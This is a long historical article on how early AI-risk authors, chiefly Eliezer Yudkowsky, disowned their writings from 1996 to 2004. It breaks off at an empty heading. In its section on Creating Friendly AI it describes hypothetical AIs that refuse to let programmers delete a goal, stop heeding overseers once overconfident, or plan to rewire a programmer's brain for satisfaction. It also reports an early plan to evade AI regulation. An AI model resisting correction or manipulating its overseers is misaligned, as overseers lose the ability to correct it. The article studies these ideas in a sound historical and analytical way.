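# How AI risk authors disowned their early writings, and what the originals still show

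## The early Singularity Institute and the ways an author can disown a text

In the late 1990s and early 2000s a handful of authors published plans and theories for artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than any human, and several later disowned what they had written. Most of these texts are by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI born on 11 September 1979, who was twenty when he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Institute set out to build superhuman AI. Now named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it calls for a halt to AI development because it considers human extinction the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Both the organisation and its critics therefore have a reason to care how people read the early papers.

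### From building superhuman AI to opposing it

Yudkowsky founded the Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. The history on MIRI's website gives the founders' goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". MIRI wrote that long afterwards, but Yudkowsky's posts from the time support it. Five weeks after the founding, Natasha Vita-More, who belonged to the same mailing list, asked whether the Institute meant to do research on the coming Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* (2000), "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence."

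He was just as plain in public. On 8 April 2001, in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced that the Institute had become a charity and could take tax-deductible donations. He sent a longer statement to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, which published it in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. There he wrote that the Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the first AI to surpass humans.

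MIRI dates the turn to 2000–2003, when, by its account, Yudkowsky realised that there would be a problem of aligning such an AI with human values, and the Institute moved most of its research to that problem. The Institute did not give up building AI at that point, though MIRI's summary could easily be read that way. In April 2004, the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (Nova, 2004) quoted a passage from the Institute's website that still described it as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". Timelines records that the Institute's tax filings for 2000 to 2006 gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and that the 2007 wording still began with developing AI. Organisations do leave old wording on websites and forms, so neither item is strong evidence alone, but together they suggest that the turn of 2000–2003 concerned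 which kind of AI to build and how carefully.

The Institute took its present name, MIRI, in January 2013. By MIRI's own account, its leaders grew pessimistic about alignment research in 2020, shifted much of their effort to public communication in 2023, and now want AI development stopped until someone has solved the alignment problem. The position changed twice between a plan of January 2000 and today, first from building AI quickly to building it safely, and then to halting development.

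### Singularity, seed AI, Friendly AI

"Singularity" has had many meanings, and the Institute used it narrowly to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence through technology. The name comes from the centre of a black hole, where physicists' models break down. The analogy was that people's models of the future would also break down once smarter minds were helping to shape it. Other writers later used the word for accelerating technical progress in general, and Yudkowsky now advises readers of his website to "forget the word".

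A seed AI is a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. Each redesign makes it a little better at redesigning, until it has passed the human level. The idea derives from the statistician I. J. Good. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* summarises Good's thesis that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, and that the series might run far beyond human intelligence. Yudkowsky's own attempt at a design was *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Yudkowsky (2000) announced version 2.0a on 18 May 2000 in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, telling the list that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived".

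Friendly AI, with a capital F, is Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to be benevolent and to stay so. The Institute's introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defines it briefly as an AI whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humans and humanity. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) gives a fuller definition, which covers any system advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including far more advanced ones. This definition is based on outward behaviour, so an AI can qualify without having anything like human friendship inside it.

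The Institute called its goal the Singularity and the means of reaching it a seed AI. It used "Friendliness" for the quality that would make the result worth having. Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology to produce weapons that could wipe out humanity, and he wanted superhuman AI to arrive first.

### The texts and their dates

Yudkowsky published most of these works as web pages and kept revising them under the same titles, so a surviving copy may contain sentences written after the date at the top. He announced one of them, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), on 1 January 2000 in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which gave 2010 as the target date. The circulating copy of the plan has a last-modified date of 25 April 2001.

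*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) is dated New Year's Day 2000 but has a revision date of 19 April 2001. In it, Yudkowsky recalled "a point where I was sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness to a human being. He more likely wrote this in April 2001 than in January 2000, because he credits the complication to "the invention of Friendly AI", and the version history of *Creating Friendly AI* shows that he was drafting a section of that name in January 2001. Either way, a text that readers now use as evidence of his early views already includes his recollection of even earlier ones.

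The table lists the main texts. The dates for Yudkowsky's works come largely from Timelines. He wrote the earliest of them at seventeen and the last at twenty-four.

| Date | Author | Text | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | I. J. Good | *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* | The argument that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" |
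| 18 November 1996 | Yudkowsky | *Staring into the Singularity* | An essay on what happens once computers do the research that makes computers faster |
| 1998; version 2.0a, 18 May 2000 | Yudkowsky | *Coding a Transhuman AI* | A theory of how to build a seed AI |
| 1 January 2000 | Yudkowsky | *The Plan to Singularity* | A strategy for reaching the Singularity through an open-source AI industry |
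| 1 January 2000 | Yudkowsky | *The Singularitarian Principles* | A statement of what it means to work for the Singularity |
| 2001 | Bill Hibbard | *Super-Intelligent Machines* | A proposal to make superhuman machines safe by having them value human happiness |
| 15 June 2001 | Yudkowsky | *Creating Friendly AI* | A book-length design for an AI with benevolent goals |
| 7 April 2002 (draft) | Yudkowsky | *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* | A theory of the layers that make up general intelligence |
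| May 2004 | Yudkowsky | *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* | A proposal for what a Friendly AI should be asked to do, if anyone knew how to build one |

A later critique of the Institute, by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, dates from 11 May 2012.

### Five acts that pass for one

A disavowal, in the general sense, is an author's statement of no longer holding what an earlier text says. In practice readers use the idea to cover five different acts, the last of which is not a statement at all. An invented sentence helps to separate them. Suppose that an author wrote in 1999:

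*Our team should switch on a superhuman AI by 2010, because so clever a mind will be kind, and progress matters more than caution.*

The sentence contains a schedule, a claim about how machines will behave and a ranking of values. An author could abandon any one of these and keep the others.

The mildest way to disown a text is to say that it is out of date. The author adds a notice to the page, or to the site that holds it, explaining for example that 2010 has passed or that the team has broken up. Such a notice doesn't imply that the author's views on kindness or caution have changed. The author may even keep recommending the page. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky called *The Plan to Singularity* an "obsolete document" in the same sentence where he sent readers to it for details of a programming language.

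An author replaces a text by pointing to a newer one. If the author writes, "For our current thinking, see the 2005 plan," the 1999 sentence is superseded, but the 2005 plan might repeat its claim about kindness word for word, and only someone who reads both will know. At the top of *Singularity Fun Theory*, a page from January 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) put a line to the effect that the page is "now obsoleted by" a later series of essays. He used a verb that belongs to the first kind of act to describe a replacement, so vocabulary is an unreliable way to sort disavowals.

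An author who writes "I was wrong to think that a clever mind must be kind" admits one specific error without retracting the schedule or the ranking of values. This admission also commits the author to more about the past than milder ways of disowning a text do, since people do not normally confess to mistakes they never made. Hibbard's later correction of his 2001 proposal is an admission of this kind.

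An author who rejects the text's values would write, "I no longer think that progress matters more than caution." The author could still accept every factual claim in the original sentence. Readers confuse this with admitting a factual error because both can lead to the same advice. Someone who stops expecting clever machines to be kind will probably start urging caution, and may seem to have new values when only their belief about machines has changed. Readers can also make the reverse mistake, because an author whose values have changed may be more comfortable saying they learned something new.

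Finally, the author can take the page down without comment. The invented sentence disappears, and a reader who notices has to guess whether the author was ashamed of it, thought it dangerous, or had stopped paying for the website. Copies usually remain online, however. *The Plan to Singularity* and *The Singularitarian Principles* both survive on a mirror site.

Real disavowals often combine these acts or don't distinguish between them. A blanket disavowal is the hardest to interpret, because the author disowns everything written before a certain date without naming particular claims. On his website Yudkowsky calls everything he dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". If he had written the invented sentence, "obsolete" could mean that the deadline had passed, that he had written something better, that clever minds need not be kind, or that caution should have come first.

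### What "I no longer believe this" leaves open

An author who is more explicit might say of a particular claim, "I no longer believe this." That is good evidence of what the author believes now, since authors usually know their own current opinions best. It also implies, but doesn't establish, that the author once believed the claim, because people sometimes disown ideas they merely floated or stated more firmly than they believed them.

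Evidence of what an author used to believe includes contemporaneous texts, written when the author held the belief, and retrospective accounts, in which the author later describes the belief and the reasons for it. Contemporaneous texts are not automatically more reliable, because people write them for purposes other than recording their beliefs. In the September 2000 exchange about the Institute's purpose, Yudkowsky went on to say that people debate in order to decide what to do, and not to show off "how uncertain you're pretending to be". A writer with that policy will sound sure of himself no matter how likely he thinks he is to be right.

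In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky gave 2010 as his estimate of the deadline for reaching superhuman AI before more destructive technologies arrived, and he wrote that it was "not the most likely date". Someone who remembers the plan as a forecast of superhuman AI by 2010 will think it was proved wrong when that year passed, and an author looking back might well apologise for it on those terms. The apology would be sincere, but it would misreport what he had claimed. The original text is enough to correct that mistake, but it is much less useful for establishing how confident he was in private or what first persuaded him. On those points, the author's later word may be the only evidence.

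## The singularity essays of 1996 to 2001 and their obsolescence notices

Yudkowsky began disowning his work nearly two years before he co-founded the Singularity Institute. He published *Staring into the Singularity* in November 1996, and in September 1998 he wrote that he had got "large chunks of it wrong". That essay and three texts that followed it by January 2000 all urged people to build superhuman AI, and most urged haste. He later explained one error in *Staring into the Singularity* and attached a detailed notice to *The Plan to Singularity*. For the other two texts, much of the evidence of his verdicts comes from other people's reports.

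### "As fast as possible"

In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced the first of these essays to the Extropians mailing list, which was for people who hoped that technology would carry humanity past its biological limits. He said the essay was meant to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility" of minds smarter than human. He thought it futile to discuss life after the Singularity, since nobody could picture it. Instead, he offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

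The essay opens with an argument about speed, which Papworth (2005) copied into a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Computing speed doubles every two years because engineers need about two years of work to double it. If equally capable AIs take over the work, running on the computers they are improving, their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, after which the speed is in theory infinite. The argument works only if every doubling takes the same amount of work, however fast the machines already are.

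In *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky estimated that computers would match the raw processing power of the human brain in 2021, and added, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner." The estimate may not date from 1996, because he was still revising the essay in 2001. Version 1.2.5 is dated 27 May of that year (Yudkowsky, 2001), and Papworth copied the page four years later.

Speed is only attractive if the resulting minds are safe. Two weeks after the announcement, Yudkowsky explained to a subscriber who doubted his certainty why he expected them to be. He called such minds "Powers" and argued that they would behave well because of how goals work. People pursue most goals to achieve other goals. For example, someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. A mind that keeps asking what each goal is for will end up looking for one that justifies itself,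 which he called the Meaning of Life. He argued that this goal, if it exists, holds for every mind. A Power would naturally question all its goals, so it would look for this one and act on it. He advised against building fixed rules of conduct into an AI because they might get in the way.

He did make the Power's ethics conditional, "depending on the ability of such a Meaning" to override the goals its makers had built in. He did not show that a Meaning could override them, and much of his later work on Friendly AI starts from the worry that it could not.

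In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he had been wrong to conclude that he would survive and become one of the Powers because they would be ethical. He was still sure they would be ethical, but "no longer sure that this precludes taking us apart for spare atoms", since simple efficiency might require it.

Yudkowsky remembered his earlier confidence correctly. In December 1996 he wrote that the Powers "won't knock us off". But in the same message he wrote that if human lives had no objective meaning, he didn't care "if we get ground up for spare atoms". He had already considered that outcome, in almost the same words as in his 1998 account, and thought it unlikely because he believed that human lives did have meaning. The 1998 account leaves out this exception, which makes him look a little more naive than he was.

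After admitting large errors in his essay, he also became more willing to accept human extinction for the sake of the Singularity, rather than more cautious. He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity was "fairly unaffected" by whether the relevant probabilities were 0% or 90%, and he asked whether it was "so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater".

### A mind that starts with no goals

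The second text brought the argument about goals to a wider public. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, which he updated in 2000, that "Our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors." He expected some technology to raise intelligence above the human level "almost certainly within your lifetime", unless people blew themselves up first. He thought each further improvement might then take only months or even days.

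Yudkowsky's central claim was that an AI with no goals could reason its way to some. *Real meaning of life has been found*, a much later forum post, quotes the passage in which he asked whether an AI with "a blank-slate goal system" could do this, and answered yes. The C2 Wiki page *The Singularity* preserves one of his premises, that a more intelligent mind is more likely to discover what life is really for, better able to bring it about, and more likely to act on it. In a footnote, he acknowledged that some people disputed the last part, but replied that they were wrong and that he needed only a small difference in favour of intelligence to make a choice possible.

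A little algebra shows why a small difference would do. Let p be the probability that life has a real meaning and V the value of achieving it. Let s be the chance that superhuman minds achieve it, and h the chance that humans do so unaided. If life has no meaning, every action is worth zero, so that case cannot favour one action over another. Creating superhuman minds is then better than not creating them by

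p × (s − h) × V

which is positive whenever p is above zero and s is larger than h. Someone who thinks it very unlikely that life has a meaning should still build the AI.

This calculation has no separate term for human survival. If life is meaningless, killing everyone destroys nothing of value, and if it has a meaning, the superhuman minds will know better than we do whether humans matter. The argument therefore depends on s being larger than h, which depends in turn on the claim that smarter minds are more likely to act on what is right. If that claim is false, s could be close to zero, and building the AI could destroy the only creatures who might have achieved anything. A commenter on the forum post questioned an earlier step, asking why an AI without goals would do the calculation at all. The commenter added that even if the AI worked out which goal it ought to have, it would still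 need a reason to adopt it.

### Outracing nanotechnology

*The Plan to Singularity* describes how Yudkowsky wanted to bring the singularity about. He defined success as the existence of at least one mind beyond the human level that was powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe. He defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, and he thought a war that killed billions would probably count as a partial failure. He considered AI the best candidate for success and nanotechnology, the construction of materials and machines atom by atom, the most likely cause of failure. He wrote that "to avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology."

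His target date followed from this race. He did not know how quickly either technology would advance, and acknowledged that both might be slow. But he wrote, "We also can't count on delaying until 2020", so he set 2010 as the target and preferred 2005. His own figures suggest that this was demanding. In the FAQ he had put the brain at 10^17 operations per second and noted that IBM hoped to reach 10^15 by 2005. If computer speeds doubled every two years after that, the best computer of 2010 would have had less than a tenth of the brain's raw power.

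The short deadline ruled out a small private project. Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one team to build on a realistic budget, because the team would spend all its money writing and testing a few simple algorithms and starting on its tools. He wanted the work to move as fast as the Web had grown. Small groups had designed the Web's core technologies, and a great many other people had supplied its content.

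He therefore proposed to develop the central AI architecture, called Aicore, as open-source software. He argued that each brilliant idea uses up resources in a closed project but attracts more programmers in an open one. Volunteers would join more readily if the software was already useful to them, so the plan also called for an industry.

He planned a modest product, a programming tool that would start as an intelligent debugger. He thought earlier AI companies had fallen into a trap by trying to replace human experts. The human brain has a region for vision but none for code, so he compared programmers to blind painters. A program with a sense for code could make software cheaper, and information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States. He expected companies to invest in better versions and the improvements to be added to the shared architecture. He cited Eurisko,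 a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in game-playing and chip design, as evidence that a program could do profitable things no human had done.

Yudkowsky planned for a nonprofit, the future Singularity Institute, to pay for the first prototype and the final seed AI, and to run the finished program on rented supercomputers. He expected to start with one or two full-time developers and hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually fund the rest.

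He also planned for opposition. He thought the safest path included "no interference from politicians". His supporters, he wrote, should be ready to resist attempts to regulate AI development, or to evade the regulations if they passed, and the open-source project could move to Australia or China if necessary. He had already dropped an earlier version's plan to run the final program on volunteers' computers across the Internet, mainly because such a public effort would have been an easy target for legislation.

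### What the Plan's notice took back

The circulating copy, version 1.0.10, opens with a note that "much of this document has become obsolete" since the Institute was created in July 2000. Yudkowsky put short reminders of the note further down the page. He must have written the note between that July and 25 April 2001, when he last modified the file. The copyright line stops at 2000, so he may have written it early in that period.

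He listed what had changed. An AI industry might be unnecessary, and the Institute did not plan at that time to use open-source development. A private research team would design the seed AI in three stages, replacing the plan's longer sequence of technologies. The advice on how to set up an institute was out of date because the Institute now existed.

He explained in one sentence that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one "using fewer resources than previously thought", and referred readers to *Coding a Transhuman AI 2* for that understanding. The industry and the volunteers were meant to supply labour that no single team could provide, but a single team could do the job if it was smaller.

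So Yudkowsky marked the plan obsolete because he had become more optimistic about building superhuman AI. He thought the goal was closer than when he wrote the plan, and he wanted to pursue it with fewer people watching. Readers who know that he later campaigned against building such AI can easily mistake "obsolete" at the top of this page for an early sign of that change.

Yudkowsky didn't quite give up the old strategy either. If seed AI proved harder than expected, he wrote, the plan "would still be a valid fallback". This is unusual for an obsolescence notice, since it commits the author to the text under certain conditions. Anyone who later concluded that seed AI was harder than he had hoped could have cited the notice as a reason to go back to the plan.

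The notice doesn't mention the reasons for wanting a Singularity, the race against nanotechnology, the target date or the readiness to evade regulation, so it isn't evidence that he had dropped these views by April 2001. It doesn't prove that he still held all of them either, because people who update a page for practical reasons don't usually reconsider the moral views on it.

The notice deals only with resources and does not mention Friendly AI, although Yudkowsky last edited this plan for building an AI at about the time he was working out how to make one benevolent. In April 2001 he sent the draft of *Creating Friendly AI* to the community for comment, calling it the "open commentary" version and warning that it was not yet the official launch. If he wrote the notice in 2000, the omission needs no explanation. If he wrote it in April 2001, he apparently didn't think the new work made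 the old strategy dangerous.

### From "a bit obsolete" to "the greatest mistake"

The Meaning of Life FAQ was a more obvious candidate for a safety warning, since its argument implied that nobody needed to give an AI good goals, but Yudkowsky's first recorded verdict on it was mild. A subscriber to the Extropians list had been asking why people should go on living and whether a thinking AI would want to preserve itself. On 25 January 2002, Yudkowsky referred him to the FAQ, remarking that "it's a bit obsolete in the light of 'Creating Friendly AI'". He added that it was written for a nontechnical audience, but that for questions like these "it's a good place to start". His message includes the words "As I said", so he had already described the FAQ this way at least once.

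By January 2002 he had published a book-length argument that programmers must design an AI's benevolence deliberately. He had also written, in the revised *Singularitarian Principles* of April 2001, that he no longer knew whether the ethics of a superhuman mind would look like kindness. He had most of the grounds he needed to call the FAQ dangerously wrong, but he still recommended it to a newcomer in a short email. He may have been making allowances for a beginner. Still, the most natural reading is that he considered Friendly AI an improvement on the FAQ and did not yet see the FAQ as a serious error.

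The page was still circulating on 13 September 2002, when a blog about robots reposted its opening under the line "Published 1999 and updated 2000". The repost included no warning, which is weak evidence that the original had none, because the blogger could easily have left it out.

On C2 Wiki, one contributor had recommended the FAQ as essential reading. Below the link, another contributor, or the same one after a change of mind, added that Yudkowsky had later called it "The greatest mistake he ever made". This contributor explained that Yudkowsky did not believe in taking such pages down, but that there was now "a nifty warning at the top", and told readers they were "sadly (and fatally) deluded" if they thought AIs would automatically be nice to them.

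The note is undated. The link above it leads to Yudkowsky's own domain, but in a January 2002 message he gave a different address for the FAQ, so the note is probably later than that message. A comment further down mentions Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but contributors could add to any part of the page at any time.

The wording is also uncertain. The contributor put the phrase in quotation marks, but Yudkowsky almost certainly would not have written "he ever made" about himself, so at least the pronoun is not his. He might have written "the greatest mistake I ever made", or something weaker that the contributor sharpened. The mistake he meant might also have been the belief behind the FAQ rather than the decision to publish it. The contributor does not quote the warning either. If the remark about deluded readers paraphrases it, Yudkowsky had admitted a specific factual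 error at the top of the page. If the remark is the contributor's own, the warning may have been little more than the word "obsolete".

Even with these doubts, the two verdicts differ greatly, and the mild one is much better documented. Yudkowsky seems to have reached the harsh one only some time after he invented Friendly AI, when he had thought further about what would have happened if he had acted on the argument. Someone who knew only the later report would probably think he recoiled from the FAQ as soon as he invented Friendly AI, but the message of January 2002 is evidence against that.

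Later discussions add little about the FAQ itself. In *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now*, a forum thread, a reader noted that Yudkowsky was clearly terrified of the Singularity he had once treated as life's purpose. One reply, apparently Yudkowsky's own, dismisses everything he wrote before about 2003, the FAQ included, as "me as a kid". The disavowal did not persuade everyone. *Real meaning of life has been found* says that Yudkowsky was right in 2000 and abandoned the view because of "irrational beliefs", and it seeks others who still agree with it.

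### The "obsolete" folder and a claim about a few sentences

At some point Yudkowsky began moving old pages on his website into a folder named "obsolete", which put the word in their web addresses. By January 2010 the folder held his list of recommended books, which was then about ten years old and also carried a warning. A 2008 link to the FAQ still used an address outside the folder, so he may have moved that page after 2008.

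The folder gave readers less information than the Plan's notice had. A list of books becomes obsolete when better books come out, even if its owner regrets none of the old recommendations. The word fits less well for an argument that an AI will find the right goals by itself, when its author has decided that the argument is false. Neither the shared folder name nor the site-wide cut-off date that Yudkowsky later adopted distinguishes between the two cases.

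One reader thought Yudkowsky applied the "obsolete" label too freely. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a forum discussion from roughly ten years after *Creating Friendly AI*, the reader complained that he had condemned, deleted or held back much excellent work, and attributed this to "brand control". The reader wrote that even *The Singularitarian Principles* had a big "obsolete" warning at the top, "ostensibly for just a few sentences" that supported "the Singularity" when they should have supported "a friendly Singularity".

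The warning was probably added later. The mirror copy of version 1.0.2, which Yudkowsky revised on 19 April 2001, opens with the title and dates and has no such notice. The same mirror site includes the notice on the Plan, so whoever made the copies did not routinely remove notices.

The Principles describe a movement and ask for effort more than a timetable. Yudkowsky graded the effort in percentages: 25% for people who help when an opportunity arises, 50% for those who look for opportunities, and 80% for those who plan and create them. He gave the reason for this work under the heading "Apotheosis", where he held out the prospect of "endless growth for every human being". He accepted that this future might be unattainable and that superhuman minds might break people up for atoms. In that case, he suggested, "perhaps" the machines would be right and humans who understood the issues would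 agree.

Yudkowsky defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence by technology is desirable, "and who works to that end". The definition appears in the preface and again, almost unchanged, in the section on activism. Adding "friendly" in both places would be a very small edit, so the reader has a point about the number of words. He had left room for the change, since he allowed members to qualify the term by "advocating only a particular kind of Singularity". The revised text also contains remarks on Friendly AI, including the hope that a powerful AI might respect the choices of individual humans.

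That edit would require others, however, because other parts of the text depend on the definition being neutral about the outcome. Under the principle he called Globalism, a Singularitarian had to be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity, whatever that was. A member could believe that the Singularity would "exterminate humanity and go on to better things", as long as they expected to die too. That person meets the existing definition, but if it required a friendly Singularity, they would be working for the outcome that the movement existed to prevent.

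The rule about rivals would have to change too. Yudkowsky wrote, "We're united by the fact that your success counts as my success", and he excluded anyone who would regard another person's Singularity as a failure. This rule makes sense if every superhuman AI is equally welcome. But if only a carefully designed one is safe, a careless colleague who finishes first has not succeeded for anyone, and a responsible member might have to try to stop that colleague.

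The reader was roughly right about how many sentences state the support outright, but wrong to infer that the rest could stand without them. The reader also offered no evidence that Yudkowsky had his reputation in mind when he added the warning. The change from "a Singularity" to "a friendly Singularity" was reason enough to mark the whole text, although the Principles contain a good deal that he had no evident reason to take back, such as the insistence on technology over mysticism.

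## Creating Friendly AI: a book-length design that its author replaced

This reader's idea of a friendly Singularity comes from *Creating Friendly AI*, which Yudkowsky split off from *Coding a Transhuman AI* in May 2001 and launched in June. Five years later he asked people to stop linking to it.

The book already disavows one of Yudkowsky's earlier views. In the FAQ on the meaning of life, he had trusted an AI without goals to work out the right ones. In the book, he wrote that he had spent "at least one or two years" relying entirely on the possibility of an objective morality, and had since changed his mind. He had realised that even if such a morality existed, a mind might need some starting content to find it. Once he accepted that, he could also accept that there might be no objective morality. He presented this as a correction to his philosophy and did not call the old view dangerous,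 which fits his mild verdict on the FAQ seven months later.

### A design for programmers who make mistakes

Yudkowsky thought that writing lists of rules for an AI was "worse than useless" without a theory of how it would learn what was right and why it would want to. Programmers would almost certainly get some of the rules wrong, so he tried to design an AI that would help them find the errors.

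Yudkowsky wanted the design to work under harsh assumptions, and compared the job to building a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes the bridge will get half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Like the engineer, he assumed that the AI might go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it would then control advanced nanotechnology, and that its programmers had made basic philosophical errors. He planned for a rapid rise out of prudence, but also thought it was the most likely course of events.

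In Yudkowsky's design, most of the AI's goals serve other goals, as in his 1996 example of the tissue and the itch. He called these subgoals, and he called a goal that the AI wants for its own sake a supergoal. An AI that wants a wet sponge and believes that water wets sponges will put the sponge in water. If it believed that fire wets sponges, it would set the sponge on fire, but better information would correct this mistake. Friendliness is the design's only supergoal. The AI improves itself, for instance, only because it expects a more capable Friendly AI to do more good.

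Better information corrects an AI's subgoals but not its supergoals. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that has three supergoals and is certain of all of them. A programmer wants to delete the third. If the AI allows this, its future self will work towards only two of its present goals instead of all three, so it refuses, even if the third goal was a typing error. MIRI researchers later studied this problem under the name "corrigibility".

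His solution, which he called "external reference semantics", was to make the AI uncertain about its supergoals. It would treat its description of Friendliness as a set of hypotheses about something outside itself. The programmers know more about Friendliness than a young AI does, so whatever they type about right and wrong counts as evidence. Deleting a goal that they call mistaken therefore helps the AI achieve its own aims.

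### Correcting a wrong goal

Yudkowsky calculated how much one statement from a programmer should change the AI's mind. The calculation fits a traffic-control AI he mentions elsewhere in the book, which might run over pedestrians to speed up traffic simply because it has never considered that this is bad.

Suppose the programmers told this AI to move cars through the city as fast as possible and forgot to mention pedestrians. It has a plan to send cars along the pavements, and it is 90% sure that the plan is Friendly. It also has expectations about when its programmers will speak up. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, it expects the following:

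| | Programmer approves | Programmer objects | Programmer is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| The plan is not Friendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

A programmer reads the plan and objects. The plan is bad in 9,000 of the 9,009 worlds that contain an objection, so the AI's confidence that the plan is bad rises from 10% to 99.9%. It drops the plan and starts looking for what was wrong with its idea of Friendliness. The result depends mostly on the small number in the top row, which reflects the AI's belief that programmers hardly ever object to good plans.

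The same table gives the AI a reason to show people its plans. If it acts at once, it has a 10% chance of doing harm. If it describes the plan first and goes ahead unless somebody objects, the chance falls to 1%, because the bad plan gets through in only 1,000 worlds. If it waits for explicit approval, the chance is 0.1%. In one of the book's imaginary dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its "mommy and daddy", and the AI takes this as an instruction to turn the universe into copies of him. The improved version of the AI asks him whether that is what he meant, because it reasons that a ten-second delay would do much less harm than wrongly obliterating the Midwest.

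The AI trusts its programmers because they told it that their statements were reliable. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular, but replied that the AI could test their reliability. If one in five of the statements they marked as 99% certain turned out false, it would learn to read "99%" as 80%. That works for statements about traffic, but it is harder to see what test would expose a false statement about right and wrong.

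The AI also has less reason to ask its programmers as it becomes more confident. An AI that is 99.99% sure of its plan expects waiting to prevent harm in at most one case in 10,000. This does not matter if its confidence is justified, but if a mistake caused that confidence, the AI will stop listening to its programmers just when they most need it to listen.

### Where the goal came from

An AI that learns from its programmers' approval might come to treat approval as the goal. In another of Yudkowsky's dialogues, such an AI offers to rewire its programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction and convert galaxies into contented brain tissue. When the programmer protests, the AI says he will soon be satisfied with this idea too.

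To prevent this, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to ask what had caused each statement, and eventually what had caused its own goals. He suggested starting with spelling. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects it. From this the AI can learn that the programmer's intention produced the sentence, that a slip of the finger changed it, and that only the intention has authority. Next it could learn to recognise when the programmer was wrong about a fact. Finally, it would apply the same reasoning to its own code. If a bug, stray radiation or a bad design decision had made it different from what its makers intended, it would rewrite itself as they should have written it.

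This raises the question of whose intentions count. Yudkowsky didn't want the answer to depend on which team built the AI, so he proposed basing it on the mental traits that all humans share. He imagined overlaying everyone's preferences. Selfish preferences would mostly cancel out, since each centres on a different person, while altruistic ones would reinforce each other like the light in a laser. He called the design that led to this conclusion "still very tentative". The laser comparison assumes that unselfish people want roughly the same things, but they have fought each other over religion and politics for centuries. Yudkowsky returned to the question of what humanity as a whole would want in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004).

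He also allowed for the possibility that the book was wrong. He imagined a later researcher writing *Creating Friendlier AI*, with a better design and "an utterly different underlying philosophy". A truly perfect Friendly AI, he wrote, would see that the new book was right and redesign itself to match. When he later declared *Creating Friendly AI* out of date, he was doing what he had wanted the AI to be able to do. But an AI can adopt its designers' better theory only if the part of it that recognises mistakes already works, so the book's obsolescence matters much more if the error lies in that part.

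### Why an AI would not hit back

A long chapter discusses people's tendency to assume that an AI would have human motives. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine punching an AI in the nose. A very young AI notices that a fist has hit it and decides not to stand there again. A slightly older one works out that the person did it on purpose, and asks whether the punch was necessary. To think of hitting back, it would have to understand that the person was hostile to it in particular, that two people can be opponents as in a game of chess, and that people are less likely to hit someone who retaliates. Humans skip these steps because they evolved an instinct to retaliate. Instincts that complex, he argued, "don't just materialize spontaneously in source code".

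He often met the objection that an AI would notice that retaliation was useful and give itself an instinct for it. He answered that humans need instincts because brain cells are slow, sending about 200 signals a second. An AI on a computer running at two billion steps a second could work out each time whether to retaliate, and making the response automatic would speed it up by perhaps 1%, or far less. The instinct would also sometimes make it retaliate when this damaged its actual goals, so by its own standards the change would do more harm than good.

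Yudkowsky extended the argument to selfishness. He wrote that a mind whose goals revolve around itself has "something that's added", and that an AI without it is not suppressing anything. A reader in *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ* similarly concluded that an AI would not come to resent its servitude, because that kind of hatred belongs to evolved minds. Much of the book depends on this argument, since Yudkowsky thought it hopeless to keep a selfish superhuman mind enslaved.

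This is a good argument against expecting the robot rebellions found in films, but it does not make AI safe, since the traffic controller kills pedestrians without resenting anybody. It also depends on an AI containing only what its programmers put there or what it works out for itself. In a footnote, Yudkowsky allowed that a fairly stupid AI might pick up the idea of punching back from human literature, and might just as easily burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it. He treated this as a curiosity, but it deserves more weight now that programmers train language models on enormous quantities of human writing.

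### The redirection of 2006

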